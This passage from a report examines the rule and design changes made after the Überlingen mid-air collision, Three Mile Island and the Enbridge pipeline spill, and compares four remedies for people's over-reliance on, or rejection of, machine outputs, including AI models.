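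## Rules and designs adopted after such failures, and their results

Regulators and companies have had to change their rules after accidents without waiting for better experiments. The rule change whose effects have been measured best followed a mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. The crew of one aircraft did the opposite of what its collision-avoidance system advised, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

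### How two aircraft agree to move apart

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* and Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe how it works:

1. Each aircraft's TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft. Their replies give their distance, direction and altitude.
2. It calculates how long it will be until the aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "Traffic, traffic" when less than 48 seconds remain, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft.
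3. At 35 seconds it issues a "resolution advisory", such as "Climb, climb". To choose a direction, it compares how much vertical separation a climb and a descent would produce.
4. The two systems exchange their choices by radio. If both have chosen to climb, the aircraft with the lower identification number keeps its choice and the other switches to a descent.
5. It recalculates every second and can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction.

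Despite its name, a resolution advisory requires an immediate response, unlike the cockpit "advisories" in the FAA's three-level scheme.

Because the two instructions are coordinated, doing the opposite of an instruction is more dangerous than ignoring it. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 35 seconds from colliding. The pilots take five seconds to react and another three to reach the usual climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. If both crews comply, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart vertically. If one crew complies and the other flies level, they pass about 700 feet apart. If the crew told to climb descends instead, at the same rate as the other aircraft, they collide.

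### The collision over Überlingen

A Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. A single controller in Zurich was managing both, along with a third aircraft on another screen. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and his main telephone line. A German controller saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

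| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The German accident investigators (BFU) wrote in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that when the advisory sounded, a copilot with no assigned duties on the flight said, "It says climb." The commander replied, "He is guiding us down."

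The Tupolev's crew believed that another aircraft was close, since they had watched it on their display and then seen it through the window. They had begun to descend before TCAS told them to climb. BFU thought the commander may have kept descending because he trusted controllers, doubted that TCAS had the authority to overrule one, or did not know that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite instruction. It could not tell which of these applied, but thought the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

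The main problem was therefore conflicting authority, and the case only partly meets this report's definition of suppression. The Tupolev crew's documents did not resolve the conflict. The aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "back-up". The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised with the system in a simulator. DHL had trained its pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instructions.

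The BFU named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory. It said the contradictory rules and the Zurich centre's night staffing had made the accident possible.

The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while a DC-10 was descending as its own TCAS had instructed. The pilots saw each other in time, but the 747's sudden dive seriously injured nine people. Japan's recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision. In a bulletin the same month, EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic organisation, described another case, in which a controller told a Boeing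 737 to descend seconds before an oncoming aircraft received a TCAS instruction to descend.

### A new rule and a new version of the software

In March 2003, ICAO adopted clearer rules, which took effect on 27 November that year. ICAO stressed that pilots should follow a resolution advisory and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The BFU's recommended wording allowed pilots to disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Some exception is necessary because TCAS cannot detect mountains, storms or aircraft without transponders.

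Engineers also examined why TCAS had not reversed its instructions once both aircraft were descending. Kuchar and Drumm explain that the Tupolev's unit was responsible for starting a reversal. That unit calculated that the two aircraft would miss each other, because its prediction of the Tupolev's path assumed the crew was climbing as instructed. Even if the Boeing's unit had been responsible, the software did not allow a reversal while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as they were throughout.

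European researchers proposed that TCAS should check whether the aircraft was actually following the advisory, and that the 100-foot limit should be removed. They estimated that more than 50 times a year in Europe, crews flew against an advisory and did not get a needed reversal, enough to cause a collision about once every four years. Version 7.1 of the software, published in 2008, permits more reversals in these situations. It also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "Level off, level off".

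The new rule asked pilots to obey, whereas the new software gave some protection when they did not.

### Do pilots now comply?

There seems to be no comparable measurement of compliance from before November 2003, so nobody can say how much the rule improved it. Later measurements show that many responses still do not fully comply.

Kuchar and Drumm report that, for climb advisories near Boston between June 2005 and January 2006, only 13% of pilot responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes. In another 63%, pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction.

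*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The table shows how pilots responded to first advisories that lasted for at least the time given.

| Time after the advisory | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8 seconds** | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| **12 seconds** | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
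| **16 seconds** | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

The figures for eight seconds exaggerate the problem. A pilot who reacts in the expected five seconds needs about three more to reach the required rate. Most of the advisories told pilots to level off, and an aircraft that had been climbing could easily still be climbing eight seconds later. That probably explains much of the fall in opposite responses between eight and twelve seconds. At 16 seconds, about one response in nine was still in the wrong direction.

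Fortune (2015) describes an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which about 25% of pilots did not take the correct action, and 36% did not for follow-up alarms. The three studies used different methods and airspace, so they do not show a trend.

Pilots report fewer failures than the radar data suggest. EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, about 36% had received an advisory in the previous five years, and about 15% of those had been involved in a case where the crew did not follow one. The most common reason, according to EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, was having the other aircraft in sight, which was given in 45% of cases.

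Michalski and Drozdowski doubt that this explains the radar results, because pilots also failed to comply at high altitudes, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft. But their figures for climb and descend advisories fit the explanation better if one counts only responses opposite to the advisory. After eight seconds, these made up 22% of responses below about 10,000 feet (24 of 107) and 6% above it (9 of 163). Most failures at high altitude were weak responses, which disbelief does not explain well.

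A pilot who can see the other aircraft has information that TCAS lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and does not know what instruction the other crew has received from TCAS. This is a reason to treat the two parts of the rule differently. Not following an instruction to climb because the other aircraft is clearly in view will often be harmless, but descending instead defeats the coordination between the two aircraft.

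Following needless advisories causes fairly little disruption. TCAS issued about nine a day around Boston, many of them to pilots approaching parallel runways who could probably see each other. A response typically moves an aircraft 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) reports that the disruption is still large enough that some aviation organisations want fewer advisories.

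Some newer aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically. Airbus introduced an autopilot mode on the A380 that follows the advisory unless the pilots disconnect it. This mode should reduce late responses as well as wrong ones. At Überlingen, the Boeing's captain responded correctly, but his aircraft took 12 to 14 seconds to reach a rate of descent for which TCAS allows about eight. Michalski and Drozdowski compared aircraft types but not autopilot modes, so their results do not show how much the automatic mode helps. But if the advisory is wrong, the aircraft will begin to follow it before anyone has had time to question it.

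### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In November 1980 the NRC issued requirements for displaying core temperatures and training operators. Reactors of the same general type as Three Mile Island's had to display these temperatures up to at least 1,800°F, instead of 700°F, with a backup display that reached 2,300°F. Operators also had to be able to call up a map of the core showing the reading at each position. The map lets them see whether a strange reading stands alone, which suggests a bad sensor, or matches nearby readings.

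The NRC required plant owners to train operators to recognise and manage a badly damaged core, and to give each shift an adviser with engineering training. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators respond to symptoms. An operator who sees a very high core temperature now starts to restore cooling without first having to find the cause, so an innocent explanation is less likely to delay the response.

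No US power reactor has had a comparable accident since 1979. This is weak evidence that the new displays helped, because such accidents were already rare and the NRC changed many other rules at the same time.

### Pipelines after the Enbridge spill

Enbridge's ten-minute shutdown rule failed in 2010 because the staff accepted column separation, a gap in the oil, as an explanation for the alarms.

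According to National Energy Board (2013), a report by Canada's pipeline regulator, the company now treats a confirmed column separation as one sign of a leak, and the operator must shut the line down when there are three signs. This corrects the most serious flaw in the old reasoning, because a rupture can itself cause column separation. The leak-detection analyst must also finish assessing an alarm in time for the operator to meet the ten-minute limit.

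Enbridge clarified who makes decisions, added pipeline ruptures to its standard training, and required operators to sign a form at each shift handover. It doubled the staff working on leak detection and pipeline control. One pipeline had far more false alarms than a similar one, and better calculations reduced them.

The regulator inspected the control room in 2012 and concluded that staff had the tools to avoid repeating their mistakes. Its evidence was limited to simulations and two large leaks since 2010. Staff had detected both leaks in an acceptable time and then immediately shut the lines down. The regulator also found improperly completed handover forms and new procedures that managers had not yet approved. An unapproved draft procedure had helped keep the broken line running in 2010.

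The ten-minute limit is Enbridge's own rule, and US federal rules are looser. A regulation adopted in 2022 requires operators of many new or replaced pipelines to close valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. It sets no fixed deadline for deciding whether a rupture has occurred, which took Enbridge 17 hours.

Other companies have since repeated Enbridge's mistake. In October 2021 a leak-detection system on an offshore oil pipeline in southern California raised eight alarms over about 13 hours, and controllers stopped and restarted the line several times. The NTSB found that insufficient training contributed to their failure to shut down and isolate the line. Measuring how well leak detection works in general would require counts of the leaks that operators missed and the times they shut down a sound pipeline, which this spill and Enbridge's two successes don't provide.

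### Four remedies compared

These changes and others described earlier fall into four groups. The table shows when each remedy works best and its drawbacks if the machine is wrong.

| Remedy | Works best when | Cost when the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to follow the machine** | There are only seconds to act, and the action does little harm | People carry out the error |
| **Duty to stop until someone explains the output** | Stopping is safe | An unnecessary shutdown |
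| **Required independent check** | There is time, and a separate source exists | The price of the check and any delay |
| **Record of overrides, reviewed against outcomes** | Decisions are frequent and people learn the results | Little, unless reviewers punish correct overrides |

The case for **a duty to follow** is clearest in collision avoidance, where the crew has no time to investigate and each aircraft depends on the other. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory correctly. But the compliance evidence shows that a rule alone does not make people obey. Regulators have also disagreed about where such a duty makes sense. In *The Organisational Precursors to Human Automation Interaction Issues in Safety-Critical Domains*, Rozzi (2015) studied an American alarm that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low. The NTSB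 wanted to require controllers to pass the alarm's alerts on to pilots, while the FAA saw it as an "attention director". The alarm was known for nuisance alerts, which a strict duty would have required controllers to pass on too.

A general duty to follow an AI system would be hard to justify. TCAS performs one narrow task, and 11 years passed between the approval of version 7.0 and the publication of version 7.1. A general-purpose AI model may be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, and its developer may replace it within months. A duty to follow such a model would require testing it on each task, and again after each update. That much testing is realistic for a system that detects one disease on one type of scan, but not for a chatbot that answers any question.

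**A duty to stop** puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue. Enbridge could have prevented most of its spill by leaving the pipeline shut down after the first alarm. The rule doesn't suit an aircraft in flight or a hospital patient who needs treatment either way. Frequent false alarms also make it expensive, and people then look for ways around it.

The rule's weak point is the word "explain", because a wrong explanation, like the one Enbridge's staff accepted, can satisfy it. AI systems could make this worse, because a chatbot can produce a fluent reason for continuing as easily as one for stopping. A better rule would require a result that would be expected if the harmless explanation were true but not if there were a real fault. For column separation, that result could have been pressure returning after staff pumped in enough oil to fill the gap.

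The false missile warnings are good evidence for requiring an independent check, because staff at the radar sites could report that they saw nothing. Such a check helps keep operators from trusting a wrong output as well as from rejecting a correct one. However, the check can itself be wrong, like the South Pole ozone reading that misled NASA, and a slow check would have been useless at Mount Salak.

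With AI, the main difficulty is finding an independent check. Two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and a model's review of its own answer is an even weaker check. A model's explanation is part of its output, so it is not a second source. Original documents, physical measurements and tests with known answers are better checks. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials found the chatbot's error by reading the intelligence behind its report.

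**A record of overrides** helps with later decisions, not the current one. In Nairobi's clinics, clinicians resolved more warnings after several changes, including feedback on unresolved warnings, so the improvement cannot be attributed to feedback alone. Airlines can already compile such a record from flight data, and IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance to TCAS Using FDM* describes a method for scoring pilots' responses.

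A useful record of an override must include the person's reason as well as the result. Michalski and Drozdowski did not examine why pilots failed to comply, so it is impossible to tell from their data whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight or reacted late. Reviewers also need to judge an override by what the person knew at the time, or they will discourage people from rejecting wrong outputs.

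These records are less useful for AI because models are updated often and their accuracy varies between tasks. Suppose an organisation gets 20 surprising outputs a month, about half of them correct, and the developer replaces the model every six months. The record for each version would contain 120 cases, enough to estimate the share of correct outputs to within about nine percentage points. If the cases are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, there are only 12 of each, and the margin grows to about 28 points. The developer will replace the model before the organisation knows which surprising outputs to trust. The organisation could shorten the wait by keeping old cases with known answers and testing each new version on them before anyone relies on it.
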